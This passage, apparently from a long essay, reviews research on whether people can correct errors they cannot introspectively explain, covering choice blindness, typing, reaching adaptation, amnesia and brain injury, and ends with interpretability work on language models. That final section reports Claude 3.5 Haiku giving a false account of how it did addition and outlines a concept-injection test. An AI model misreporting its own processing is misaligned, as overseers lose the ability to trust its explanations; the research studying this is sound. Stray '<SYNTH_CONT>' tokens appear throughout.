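Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a swap. The psychologist Emily Pronin coined the term "introspection illusion" for a related kind of overconfidence, in which people think they have direct insight into the origins of their own mental states but distrust other people's introspection. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that one cause is a lack of feedback. Without a clear error signal, people may keep believing false theories about themselves. For example, an insomniac who blames stress can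 nearly always find some stress to blame, and can attribute a good night's sleep in a stressful week to exhaustion.

### Did people really fail to notice?

Some participants may have noticed the swap but trusted the experimenter more than their own memory. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants received cues about the experimenter's competence. They were more likely to report a mismatch when the experimenter seemed unreliable.

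This could mean that they became more willing to speak up or that they checked more carefully. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out the possibility that people were merely afraid to say something was odd. In another study, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice in a later memory test, which is hard to explain as politeness. But how carefully people check clearly matters. Johansson and colleagues say they have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence that people don't routinely compare outcomes with their intentions than that they can't.

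Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether helping people remember their choice would help them detect the swaps. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, and after one of the three swaps they left the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes. The interviewer asked the student to picture the two faces again and describe, step by step, how the choice had unfolded, but never asked why the student had chosen the face. Students detected 80% of the swaps that were followed by an interview and 33% of the others.

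The difference is large, but most of these detections came late. Students noticed the swap as soon as they turned the photograph over in 32% of the interview trials and 10% of the others. They reported the rest during questioning at the end, in some cases only after the experimenter had explained the trick. The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped, though Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces.

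Their conclusion that the students' descriptions of how they chose were reliable goes too far. A student who has spent half an hour picturing a face should be better at noticing when another has been swapped in, whether or not she is right about why she chose it. Some students said that they had compared the faces by laying one over the other in their minds, and the swaps cannot show whether they did. The experiment does show that guided recall can strengthen an error signal. This supports a version of the usefulness claim in which it helps to remember the choice, rather than to know its cause.

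### Did the choice itself change?

*Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) gives the example of a girl who asks for chocolate ice cream. Her mother mishears, praises her for choosing vanilla and asks for her reasons, and the girl replies that vanilla has a more delicate flavour. She may be wrong about what she chose, or she may have come to prefer vanilla without noticing the change, in which case she is describing her new choice correctly. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett favour the second reading for at least some of the choice blindness experiments.

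*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that misleading people about what they chose can change their preferences. Forty people chose between pairs of faces, and in some pairs the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, presenting the rejected one as the person's choice. Participants then rated both faces in certain pairs for attractiveness on a ten-point scale. Without a swap, they rated the face they had chosen about 1.5 points above the other. After a swap, they rated the face they had originally chosen about a third of a point below the one they had rejected.

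A person with this new preference may sincerely and correctly say that she likes the dark-haired woman's face. But she is still wrong if she says that dark hair is why she pointed to a photograph a minute ago. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett accept that people don't know that their choice has changed or what changed it. On their reading, people therefore know what they now prefer, but not why.

### Thoughts and their causes

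Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know a great deal about their current sensations, the focus of their attention, their emotions and their plans. But they argue that people confuse this knowledge with knowledge of causes. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees when the pendulum idea came to him. Nisbett and Wilson accept that he pictured the monkeys but doubt that this was how he solved the problem.

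They also describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high-school students discussed school busing, the policy of transporting children to different schools to achieve racial integration. Each group included a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued against whatever view the group held. Most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. Asked to recall their original opinions, they remembered, on average, having opposed it all along, even though they had been reminded that the researchers could check. The students could say what they now thought, but they didn't know that they had changed their minds. This is some evidence against the idea that people revise their beliefs by keeping track of them, although it is hard to say whether revising a political opinion counts as correcting it.

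People may report their current thoughts more accurately than the causes of their choices simply because they have more evidence about their thoughts. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) describes a theory on which we interpret our own minds much as we interpret other people's, but with extra material such as inner speech and mental images. Outsiders lack that material, so it can provide introspective access even if people have to interpret it. But this also makes the reports hard to check, and there is much firmer evidence that reports of causes are often wrong than that reports of current thoughts are usually right.

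### Correcting a choice after explaining it wrongly

These experiments measured how well people explain their choices, but most of the choices could not be errors, because the stockings were identical and which face is more attractive has no correct answer.

The 2013 experiment comes closest to a test of correction, because Johansson and colleagues later showed people the same pairs and asked them to choose again. Without a swap, people chose the same face 93.3% of the time. After a swap they hadn't noticed, they returned to their original face only 43.8% of the time. Choosing at random would have produced about 50%, so there is no sign that a hidden memory of the first choice was correcting the second. After swaps they had noticed, they returned to it 82.5% of the time. Noticing may have helped, but people with firm preferences may also be more likely both to notice a swap and to repeat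 a choice.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe a more suggestive experiment on moral and political opinions. Researchers secretly reversed some of the statements people had rated, so that their ratings now expressed the opposite view. People spotted between a third and a half of these reversals straight away, but even then they assumed they had misread or misunderstood the statement the first time. They recognised that an answer was wrong but gave a false account of how it came to be wrong. This is almost a counterexample to the strong claim, but the error came from the researchers' trick rather than the participants' own thinking.

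None of these researchers tested whether people who misidentify why they got a problem wrong can still correct their answer. Such a test would need a problem with a right answer and errors with a known cause. Experiments in which people judge their own arguments as if they were someone else's come closer to this test.

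## Experiments on people who correct errors they do not report

Typing is a good way to study correction because a typed word is either right or wrong and the computer records every backspace. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected 14,841 typing errors to find out whether people can correct an error without being aware of it.

### Corrections that typists deny

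Participants heard a word of seven or eight letters and had 1.8 seconds to type it. They were fairly skilled, averaging about 75 words a minute, and could see the letters on the screen. After each word, they said whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that an error still counted if they had corrected it.

In the first of two studies, 60 people used the backspace key on 900 trials and reported no error on 173 of them (19.2%). Because some might have misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong key when answering, the 85 people in the second study had to type out "yes" or "no" in full. If they answered "no" after using the backspace key, they also saw the question "Did you try to correct?" They reported no error on 394 of the 3,817 trials with a backspace (10.3%). On 241 of those 394, they also denied having tried to correct anything.

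People who don't report a correction might have known about it and forgotten it a moment later. Pinet and Nozari tested this by looking at where in the word the corrections fell. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle, so forgotten corrections should be most common in the middle of words. But reported and unreported corrections had almost the same average position, and the share that went unreported was, if anything, highest at the two ends. This is evidence against forgetting, but it isn't conclusive, because the expected pattern comes from research on how people remember sequences of items, and memory for having pressed a key may work differently.

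Some of the denials were probably careless, since people in the second study also said they had tried to correct an error on 825 trials where they hadn't touched the backspace key. But carelessness doesn't easily explain why typists made the unreported corrections faster. They typed the next letter an average of 164 milliseconds after the backspace, compared with 182 milliseconds for reported corrections, while their typing speed before the error and after the repair was about the same in both cases.

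Typists also failed to report 23% of successful corrections but only 11% of unsuccessful ones. Pinet and Nozari suggest that when someone hits a wrong key, the right letter is usually active in the brain too. If no other letter competes, the right letter can replace the wrong one before the typist notices. If several letters compete, the correction takes longer and is more likely to fail, and the typist has time to notice. A simpler explanation is that once the word is correct, nothing on the screen reminds the typist of the error.

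These trials come close to refuting the strong claim, because someone who sincerely denies making an error cannot say what caused it. Typists did report most of their corrections, but a few clear exceptions would be enough to refute the claim. It is still uncertain whether a typist who answers "no" noticed nothing at all.

### What typists' fingers and reports respond to

In an experiment published in 2010, the psychologists Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump used a program that secretly changed what typists saw on the screen. It added errors to some words they had typed correctly and fixed some of the errors they had made. The typists' fingers slowed down after real errors, even if the program had fixed them, but not after inserted ones. When reporting their errors, however, the typists went by what they saw on the screen, taking the blame for inserted errors and the credit for words the program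 had fixed.

Rieger and Bart (2016), in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, summarise Logan and Crump's theory that typing involves two loops. An outer loop turns thoughts into words and checks the screen. An inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and checks them by touch and the feeling of the fingers moving. On this theory, typists base their reports mostly on the screen, while their fingers respond to a different error signal.

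That signal can be enough for correction. According to research by Patrick Rabbitt that Rieger and Bart cite, typists detect and correct about 60–70% of their errors even when they can't see the keyboard or what they have typed. They also hit wrong keys with less force than right ones, so the signal may start before the keystroke is complete. This fits the weak claim, since typists evidently have and can use an internal error signal, but it doesn't show that correction requires one.

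Slowing down after an error is different from correcting it. In *Characterizing the behavioural correlates of error awareness*, Niessen, Wickert and colleagues (2026) had 21 people choose among four pictures under time pressure, following a pair of rules, and then judge whether each choice was right. The participants failed to notice about 31% of their errors. Their next response took about as long after an unnoticed error (1,485 milliseconds) as after a noticed one (1,465 milliseconds). Both times were somewhat longer than the average after a correct response.

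The extra time participants took after an error didn't make them more accurate. They were right 71.3% of the time after an error and 74.4% of the time after a correct response. An error can therefore affect what people do next without their noticing it, but the effect doesn't necessarily improve their accuracy. Noticing an error may help a little, since accuracy was 72.6% after noticed errors and 68.8% after unnoticed ones, but the difference could be chance in such a small group. Earlier experiments disagree about whether noticing an error changes how much people slow down.

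### Adapting to a rotated cursor

Reaching experiments provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can cause the errors themselves. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* (Tsay, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual experiment. A participant reaches towards a target on a screen that hides her hand, and a cursor shows where the hand is. The computer then rotates the cursor's path by, say, 45°, so the cursor goes off to one side when she moves straight towards the target. Over several reaches, she learns to compensate by moving her hand in the opposite direction. Part of this is a conscious strategy of aiming elsewhere. The rest, called implicit adaptation, happens without awareness.

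Researchers can isolate the implicit part by making the cursor miss the target by the same angle wherever the hand goes. They explain this to the participants and tell them to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. The participants' hands still drift, eventually settling about 15° to 25° away from the target.

A common model describes this drift with the equation

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Ke*ₜ

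Here *x*ₜ is how far the hand has shifted by reach *t*, and *e*ₜ is the error the person sees on that reach. *K* is the fraction of the error the person learns from, and *A* is the fraction of the earlier shift they retain. Suppose the cursor always misses by 30°, *K* is 0.05 and *A* is 0.9. The hand shifts by 1.5° after the first reach and by 2.85° after the second. It stops shifting when learning and forgetting balance, at 0.05 × 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 15°.

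The equation has no term for the cause of the error, so a miss due to a rotated cursor leads to the same adjustment as an equal miss due to a tired arm. Tsay and colleagues doubt that the visible error is the right signal, partly because people's implicit adaptation is about the same for rotations of 15° and 90°. They propose that adaptation responds to the distance between the target and where the hand seems to be, but that distance doesn't identify the cause either.

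Bernier, Puygrenier and Danion (2023), in *Concurrent Implicit Adaptation to Multiple Opposite Perturbations*, had 25 people use a joystick to move a cursor to five targets. Without telling them, the researchers rotated the cursor's movement by 5°, too little to notice, in one direction for two targets and in the other direction for two more. They left the fifth target unchanged. After 300 movements, the participants were as accurate as they had been before the rotations. When the researchers removed the rotations, participants missed in the direction opposite to each rotation, which confirmed that they had changed how they moved.

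In a questionnaire afterwards, none of them mentioned that the cursor had veered to one side. Three had noticed that it no longer went where they intended. When the researchers asked for an explanation, most participants blamed fatigue or poor concentration.

This experiment is close to a clean counterexample to the strong claim. The researchers knew the cause of the errors because they had introduced it, and the participants corrected the errors but explained them wrongly. But the cause was in the equipment, so introspection could not have revealed it. A defender of the strong claim could reply that it covers only errors that arise in a person's own mind. The experiment also doesn't test the weak claim, because the cursor gave people external feedback on every movement.

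### When knowing the cause helps

Implicit adaptation can undo a correction that already works. In *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, Mazzoni and Krakauer rotated the cursor 45° counterclockwise and let people miss twice. They then explained the rotation and told people to aim at the neighbouring target, 45° clockwise from the real one. The strategy worked immediately, but as people continued, their errors grew again as the cursor drifted from the real target towards the one they were aiming at.

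Mazzoni and Krakauer propose that when someone aims at the neighbouring target, the brain predicts that the cursor will go there. The cursor instead goes to the real target, as the person wants, but this doesn't match the prediction, and adaptation gradually reduces the mismatch. In interviews, all the participants said they were frustrated at getting worse, and none knew which errors they had been reducing.

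These people knew exactly why the cursor had missed, but at first they adapted about as fast as people who had no strategy. Accurate knowledge of a cause therefore helps only if it can influence the process that makes the correction. This counts against the simplest version of the usefulness claim, that better access always means better correction.

Conscious knowledge still helped. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* describes a similar experiment in which people compensated for the drift by changing their strategy once the drift became large. Conscious aiming is also better suited to large errors. Tsay and colleagues report that it increases with the size of the rotation, while implicit adaptation doesn't. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* (Wilterson and Taylor, 2021), people practised for five days, but their implicit adaptation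 still levelled off, and much of the correction had to come from conscious aiming.

In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) changed what people believed about the cause of their errors. They increased the rotation gradually to 70° and then reduced it to 25°. They told one group about the rotation in advance, and told another only that people's movements tend to become biased over time, especially when they can't see their hands.

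Both groups compensated for the rotation about equally well. At intervals, the researchers hid the cursor and asked people to move straight to the target. Both groups still missed to one side. Compared with people in an earlier experiment who had heard neither explanation, those who knew about the rotation missed by 6.4° less, and those who expected a bias of their own missed by 9.2° more.

A misleading idea of the cause thus did not stop people from correcting their errors, but it made them worse at dropping the correction when they no longer needed it. This supports the part of the usefulness claim about precision. However, the group that expected a bias had not seen a demonstration of the rotation that the others saw, which may explain some of the difference. People also got their ideas about the cause from the researchers rather than from introspection, so the experiment shows the value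 of accurate information, whatever its source.

### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the relationship between task performance and associated verbalizable knowledge*, studied a slower kind of correction. Participants managed a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep production at a target. In each round, they chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced. Staying on target was difficult because output also depended on the previous round's output, so the same number of workers could produce different amounts.

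*Implicit learning* (Dienes and Berry, 1997) reports that practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it would respond. Detailed instruction improved their answers but not their control. Many couldn't describe what they had done, and others wrote only that they had raised and lowered the number of workers to change the output.

Someone who keeps bringing production back to the target is repeatedly correcting errors, so the experiment seems to show that people can learn to correct errors without learning to explain them. Later research suggests a less surprising interpretation. People may remember what worked in each situation, for example that hiring 700 workers restored output the last time it was at a certain level. That would help them run the factory but not predict what it would do in unfamiliar situations.

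In an experiment that Dienes and Berry describe, Marescaux and colleagues asked people how many workers to hire in various situations. They answered better when the situation came from their own earlier rounds and the target was the one they had practised with. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, add that good managers stay close to the target and so see fewer different situations than bad managers. In two experiments, people who had seen fewer situations answered fewer questions correctly. Good managers can therefore do badly on a questionnaire for reasons unrelated to unconscious knowledge.

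Participants could therefore report more of what they knew than the original questionnaire suggested. But "hire 700 workers, because that worked before" falls far short of explaining why the output was wrong, and the strong claim would require something closer to such an explanation. The experiment is only indirect evidence against that claim, because the questions were about the factory and not about people's own thinking.

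Stanley and colleagues, whose work Dienes and Berry also review, studied whether people improved at a control task before or after they could explain how to do it. After every ten rounds, participants wrote instructions for someone else. Their instructions became useful to others only about 40 rounds after their own control suddenly improved. In this task, people could make better corrections well before they could explain how. Their explanations may have come partly from looking back at what had worked.

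### The dispute over measuring awareness

Failing to describe something is weak evidence of being unaware of it. In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John proposed two requirements for a fair test of awareness. The test must cover exactly the knowledge that produced the behaviour, and it must be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that the person is conscious of. They concluded that no experiment had satisfactorily shown unconscious learning. The factory questionnaire fails the first requirement because it covered general principles, while people may have relied on memories of particular situations.

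Dienes and Berry accept much of this criticism, but they distinguish lacking conscious knowledge from not knowing that one has knowledge. In another common experiment, people memorise strings of letters that follow hidden rules and then sort new strings by whether they follow the rules. They do better than chance even when they believe they are guessing. A multiple-choice test can reveal knowledge that they don't realise they have.

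The stricter tests are appropriate for the strong claim because it is about what people can report, not what they volunteer. Pinet and Nozari's follow-up question does well on the first requirement because it was about the act the typist had just performed. It does less well on sensitivity, because a typist with a faint feeling that something had gone wrong still had to answer yes or no.

*Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* (Shalgi and Deouell, 2013) discusses conflicting findings about the error negativity, an electrical signal that appears over the front and centre of the scalp and peaks within about a tenth of a second of an error. Many studies found that the signal was about equally large whether or not people reported the error, which suggested that the brain detects errors unconsciously. Other studies found a larger signal for errors that people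 reported.

Shalgi and Deouell asked people to say whether each response was right and then bet money on that judgment. When people made an error but bet heavily that they had been right, the signal was no larger than after a correct response. When they bet little, the signal was of intermediate size. The earlier studies had probably counted many half-suspected errors as unnoticed, because some people don't report an error unless they are fairly sure of it. Shalgi and Deouell conclude that recordings of the brain's electrical activity provide no clear evidence of unconscious error processing.

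Pinet and Nozari did not ask for bets or confidence ratings, so some of their typists may have half-suspected an error and still answered "no". That would weaken the claim that the corrections were unconscious, but it would give little support to the strong claim, because a vague feeling that something went wrong isn't an accurate report of what caused the error. Such a feeling could still be an internal error signal, so the betting results are compatible with the weak claim.

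Mazzoni and Krakauer answer the concern about insensitive questions differently. If their participants had been consciously reducing the mismatch at the neighbouring target, they would have understood why they were missing the real one, but they were surprised. Their surprise is good evidence because it doesn't depend on whether the researchers asked the right question.

### Slips, mistakes and weak arguments

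Shalgi and Deouell distinguish slips, such as mistyping a familiar word, from mistakes, such as wrongly guessing the spelling of an unfamiliar one. A person who makes a mistake lacks the knowledge needed both to avoid it and to notice it.

The typing experiments are about slips, and the cursor and factory experiments are about practised control, in which people see the result of every attempt and can adjust the next one. None of them shows that people can find a flaw in a plan or an argument without knowing how they came to make it.

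In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers, and then to evaluate other people's arguments about the same problems. Using a trick from choice blindness research, they presented one of each person's own arguments as someone else's. In two experiments, 56% and 58% of the people who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong, so they weren't just being harsher in general.

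These people found fault with their own reasoning while believing that it wasn't theirs. They needed only the written argument, which anyone could have read, and a reason to examine it critically. The result suggests that rereading can reveal a weak argument without any access to the process that produced it. It also suggests that people can judge an argument better when they don't recognise it as their own, which counts against the idea that self-knowledge always helps people correct errors.

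The percentages exclude everyone who noticed the trick. Those people may have thought harder about their arguments and so remembered them better, and they might have rejected fewer. Rejecting an argument is also only part of correcting it, because the person still has to find a better one. Some people also rejected arguments for correct answers.

Showing people their own arguments as if they came from a stranger would not help with every mistake. Someone who believes that a coin is due to land heads after five tails will probably find that argument just as convincing when it seems to be someone else's.

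## Clinical studies of people unaware of their errors or deficits

Healthy typists can fix slips that they deny making, but some people with brain damage keep repeating errors that anyone around them could point out. These patients provide the strongest human evidence that awareness matters for correction. However, they are usually unaware that something is wrong, which is different from not knowing what caused it.

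### Amnesia and errors that persist

People with amnesia struggle to remember recent events, but practice still changes what they do. Psychologists explain this by distinguishing explicit memory, the conscious recollection of an experience, from implicit memory, which affects behaviour without recollection. Amnesia damages explicit memory and largely spares implicit memory. Someone with amnesia who has just read the word "blind" may forget having read it, but is still more likely than usual to think of it when asked for a word that begins with BL.

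In 1994, the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson studied learning from mistakes. *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation in healthy older adults* (Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson, 2009) describes their method. Participants had to learn which word went with a few letters, such as QU. In one condition, they made several wrong guesses before the experimenter told them the word. In the other, which psychologists call errorless learning, the experimenter told them the word immediately, so they had no chance to guess wrong.

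Page, Wilson and colleagues report in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?* that all 16 people with amnesia learned better when they were kept from making errors. Healthy adults did too, but Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) report in *Memory rehabilitation* that the method helped people with amnesia most.

Baddeley and Wilson's explanation is that a wrong guess is a kind of practice. A healthy person who guesses "bleak" and then hears that the answer is "blind" can remember that "bleak" was wrong. A person with amnesia who makes the same guess is more likely to think of "bleak" next time, but doesn't remember that it was wrong.

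Page and Wilson's group tested this explanation with 20 people who had memory impairments. The participants guessed aloud but wrote down the right answers. Later, they went through a series of words and had to say whether they had written each one down. The table shows how often they said yes after learning with errors.

| Memory impairment | Right answers | Their own wrong guesses | New words |
|---|---|---|---|
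| Moderate | 89% | 76% | 11% |
| Severe | 78% | 50% | 9% |

The participants could tell old words from new ones, but they often mistook their own errors for right answers. Similar spelling explains only part of this. After errorless learning, the moderate group accepted 37% of wrong words that began with the right letters but that only other people had guessed, and the severe group accepted 26%.

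In another test, people had to say which of two earlier tasks a word had come from. The severely impaired group answered correctly 46 times out of 77, which is not reliably better than guessing. Healthy people answered correctly 112 times out of 123.

Hunkin and colleagues argued in 1998 that errorless learning works by supporting patients' remaining explicit memory, because they found no benefit on a test of implicit memory. Page and colleagues reply that the test could not have revealed one. People had to complete a word with T as its third letter and S as its fifth, which fits the right answer "artist" but not the wrong guesses "arches" and "arrows", so the wrong guesses could not interfere. Lubinsky and colleagues used a test where wrong guesses could interfere, in which people with mild memory impairment completed word beginnings with the first word that came to mind. The participants'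 earlier mistakes influenced their answers.

These results fit the weak claim. A person who can judge a word only by how familiar it seems is checking the answer with the same memory that produced it, so a mistake seems right for the same reason it came to mind. This is much like Fleming and Daw's system with two identical signals.

These cases don't support the strong claim. The patient has forgotten that "bleak" was wrong, a fact that came from the experimenter. The patient doesn't need to know why "bleak" came to mind. A written note could store the fact, as it can for a language model that starts each conversation afresh. Gopi and colleagues describe a 19-year-old with severe memory problems who learned, over six months of training, to keep a notebook of appointments and daily activities. He then needed little help with everyday tasks, although his memory was no better. But people have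 no reason to use such an aid unless they know that their memory is poor.

### Recognising paralysis on video

Some people don't know they have a disability, or don't appreciate how severe it is. Neurologists call this anosognosia. For example, a patient whose arm is paralysed after a stroke may insist that she can move it.

*Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* (Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi, 2016) reviews case reports in which patients became aware of their paralysis after watching themselves on video. The first report described one patient. Besharati and colleagues then tried the method with two more, 15 and 89 days after their strokes, and both recognised their paralysis after seeing the video.

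The video showed only what a nurse at the bedside could see. Before watching it, the patients already had whatever information introspection and bodily sensation could give them, yet they believed they could move. They corrected this belief by seeing themselves from the outside, as someone might learn they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror. The video didn't show them what had caused the paralysis or why they had failed to notice it.

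Another study found that patients who deny their own paralysis can recognise paralysis in other people. They evidently know what paralysis looks like, so seeing themselves from outside may let them apply that knowledge to their own bodies.

The evidence for the video method is thin. The case reports had no control patients, and the person who watched the video 15 days after a stroke might soon have regained awareness without it. That is less plausible for a patient who watched at 89 days, but three patients are too few to show how often the method works. The video also corrected only the patients' beliefs about their paralysis, and they remained paralysed.

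In one experiment that Bertrand and colleagues describe, some patients watched a recording of themselves during an acute psychotic episode, while others watched an actor playing someone in that state. Both groups became more aware of their symptoms. Seeing oneself may therefore not be essential, although both groups may have become more aware because they were recovering.

People with Alzheimer's disease often overestimate how well they will do on a memory test but judge their spouse's performance accurately. A specific difficulty judging oneself could explain this, but so could reliance on outdated impressions, because a spouse's memory has usually declined less and an old impression of it may still be right. When researchers asked about a fictional patient with moderate impairment, both the people with Alzheimer's and their spouses were too optimistic. The people with Alzheimer's overestimated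 themselves less after taking the test, so some of their ability to monitor their own performance may have survived.

### Self-awareness after traumatic brain injury

Traumatic brain injuries often leave people with a poor understanding of what they can no longer do. Llorens, Noé and colleagues (2015), in *Videogame-based group therapy to improve self-awareness and social skills*, put the share of patients with impaired self-awareness at 45% to 97%. Mamman, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician reports of self-awareness after traumatic brain injury*, give the 97% figure for moderate and severe injuries and note that awareness may improve over time.

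Estimates of how many patients are unaware of their deficits depend heavily on the measure. When Llorens and colleagues interviewed 42 patients, 38% had trouble perceiving their deficits and 74% had trouble setting realistic goals. A questionnaire that compared patients' ratings of their own abilities with a relative's classified 76% as having impaired self-awareness. This comparison assumes that the relative is accurate, but relatives can be wrong too.

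Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds of awareness in these patients: knowing that a skill is impaired, noticing a problem while it is happening, and anticipating future problems. Noticing a problem as it happens is close to error detection, and anticipating problems can help prevent them. None of the three requires insight into the process that produced an error. For example, a patient may know that he leaves out steps when he cooks without knowing whether he forgets them or gets distracted.

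Even this limited knowledge has practical consequences. Mamman and colleagues read the medical records of 67 patients, including a woman who had difficulty communicating but was unconcerned about it. When a therapist offered her a slower plan for returning to work, she declined because she didn't think she needed more time.

Awareness of deficits can improve during treatment. In a study by Llorens and colleagues, patients met for an hour a week over six months to play a board game in which they answered questions about brain injury and acted out everyday problems. The number who had trouble perceiving their deficits fell from 16 to 3. But the study had no control group, and the patients started, on average, less than eight months after their injury, so some may have improved without the game.

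### Making errors or avoiding them

Even if people with amnesia learn best without errors, therapists who always prevent errors give patients no chance to practise noticing and correcting them.

Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues (2017), in *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?*, randomly assigned 54 adults to errorless learning or to error-based learning, in which patients make mistakes and learn to correct them. Both groups had eight weekly sessions at home, the first four on cooking a stir-fry and the rest on tasks related to their own goals, such as errands or computer skills.

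In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated each step and intervened before the patient could go wrong. In the error-based group, the therapist first made deliberate mistakes for the patient to catch. The patient then predicted where errors might occur and cooked the meal. After a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds for the patient to notice it, then suggested stopping to check, and gave a specific hint only if that failed. The therapist gave fewer hints as the sessions went on.

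Afterwards, the patients baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette on their own. After adjustment for their starting scores and education, the error-based group averaged 36.3 errors and the errorless group 42.6. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.0 to 11.7 errors, so the benefit could be substantial or very small. The groups did not differ significantly on a less similar task, planning a route around a zoo.

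The error-based group also became more self-aware. On average, its members rated their own abilities 5.8 points higher than their relatives rated them, compared with 10.1 points in the errorless group. This result is less certain because the confidence interval came very close to zero and the researchers examined ten outcomes without adjusting for multiple comparisons.

Six months later, the difference in awareness had disappeared, mainly because the errorless group had caught up. The groups also didn't differ in everyday competence or in their work, relationships and independence. The researchers followed up by telephone and didn't repeat the cooking test, so the trial cannot show whether the reduction in errors lasted.

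The trial was also much smaller than planned, with 54 participants instead of the 135 that Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues had aimed for in their protocol, *Comparison of error-based and errorless learning* (2013). A trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit, so the results for the zoo task and the follow-up are weak evidence that no benefit exists.

These findings are compatible with the research on amnesia. Baddeley and Wilson's participants guessed until they heard the answer, whereas the patients in this trial had help finding and correcting their mistakes. The patients in this trial may also have remembered more of what they learned, because the researchers excluded people with the most severe impairments. Whether an error helps or harms someone seems to depend on whether they can recognise it and remember the correction.

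### Video feedback and the role of awareness

Julia Schmidt and colleagues had already tested video feedback in a randomised trial, published in 2013, in which people with traumatic brain injuries prepared meals. Ownsworth and colleagues report that video combined with a therapist's comments reduced errors and improved self-awareness more than the comments alone or doing the task without either. This is better evidence that an outside view helps than the reports on paralysis, because the trial had comparison groups and measured errors as well as beliefs. But the researchers tested only the task that the patients had practised.

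An earlier analysis pooled the few available trials of feedback on errors after brain injury. Compared with a waiting list or conventional therapy, feedback improved self-awareness by 0.64 standard deviations and performance on everyday tasks by 0.90. So performance and awareness tend to improve together, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. Patients might learn to cook better through practice and separately learn from their therapist what they find difficult.

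The trial of error-based learning has the same problem. Patients in the error-based group had to recall the recipe's steps, which is known to strengthen memory, while the errorless group could copy the therapist. Ownsworth and colleagues acknowledge that recall could explain some of the benefit.

Small experiments on individual patients offer weak evidence that checking one's own work matters. Ownsworth and colleagues report that two patients who had error-based training corrected more of their own errors and relied less on the therapist while cooking. A third patient, whose errors the therapist corrected, did not significantly change his error rate and came to depend more on the therapist to check his work. With so few patients, other differences between them could explain these results.

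The broader research has similar weaknesses. Wadams, Suting and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Treatment in Acquired Brain Injury and Its Applicability to Aphasia*, found 29 studies of treatments meant to improve people's monitoring of their own thinking, with only 369 patients in total. Most of the studies followed individual patients, and only six were rated as randomised trials. All but one reported an improvement on at least one measure, but that is easier to achieve in studies that used several.

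This research supports the usefulness claim only broadly. It suggests that people correct themselves better when they learn to notice their errors and know what they find difficult, but much of that information comes from therapists, relatives and recordings. In error-based training, therapists also discussed what the errors meant, such as that they pointed to memory problems. But they taught this together with error checking, so the trial cannot show whether knowing the cause helped.

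Brain damage can impair attention, memory and reasoning along with awareness, and any of these impairments could stop a patient from correcting an error. One 24-year-old in Mamman and colleagues' records knew he had difficulty speaking and could name strategies that would help, but didn't use them consistently.

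## Tests of whether language models can report their own processing

Psychologists can rarely observe the process a person is describing. Researchers can check a language model's self-reports more directly, by recording or changing its activations.

### A false account of an addition

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced the parts of the network that led to the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits and a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

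Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. If so, its explanations are much like those of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who gave the reasons people usually give.

The answer was right, so there was nothing to correct. But suppose a model that adds in this way writes 240 + 96 = 236, changes it to 336, and explains that it had forgotten to carry the 1. The explanation would be false, because the model never carries anything, yet it would still identify the line with the error and the correct fix.

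This is one example from one model, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the network's computation. The model may also have taken the question as a request for a method of getting 95, which is what a teacher usually wants. A better test would ask about an internal state that the researchers already know, with wording that makes a textbook answer less likely.

### Concept injection

Lindsey designed such a test, called concept injection, in which the researcher creates the internal state and then asks the model about it. It works as follows:

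1. The researcher finds the model's pattern for bread, *v*, by the same kind of subtraction as for "all caps", comparing the request "Tell me about bread" with the same request about other words.
2. The researcher tells the model that it may have "thoughts" injected into its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, the researcher adds the pattern to the activations *h* at one layer, so that they become *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength.
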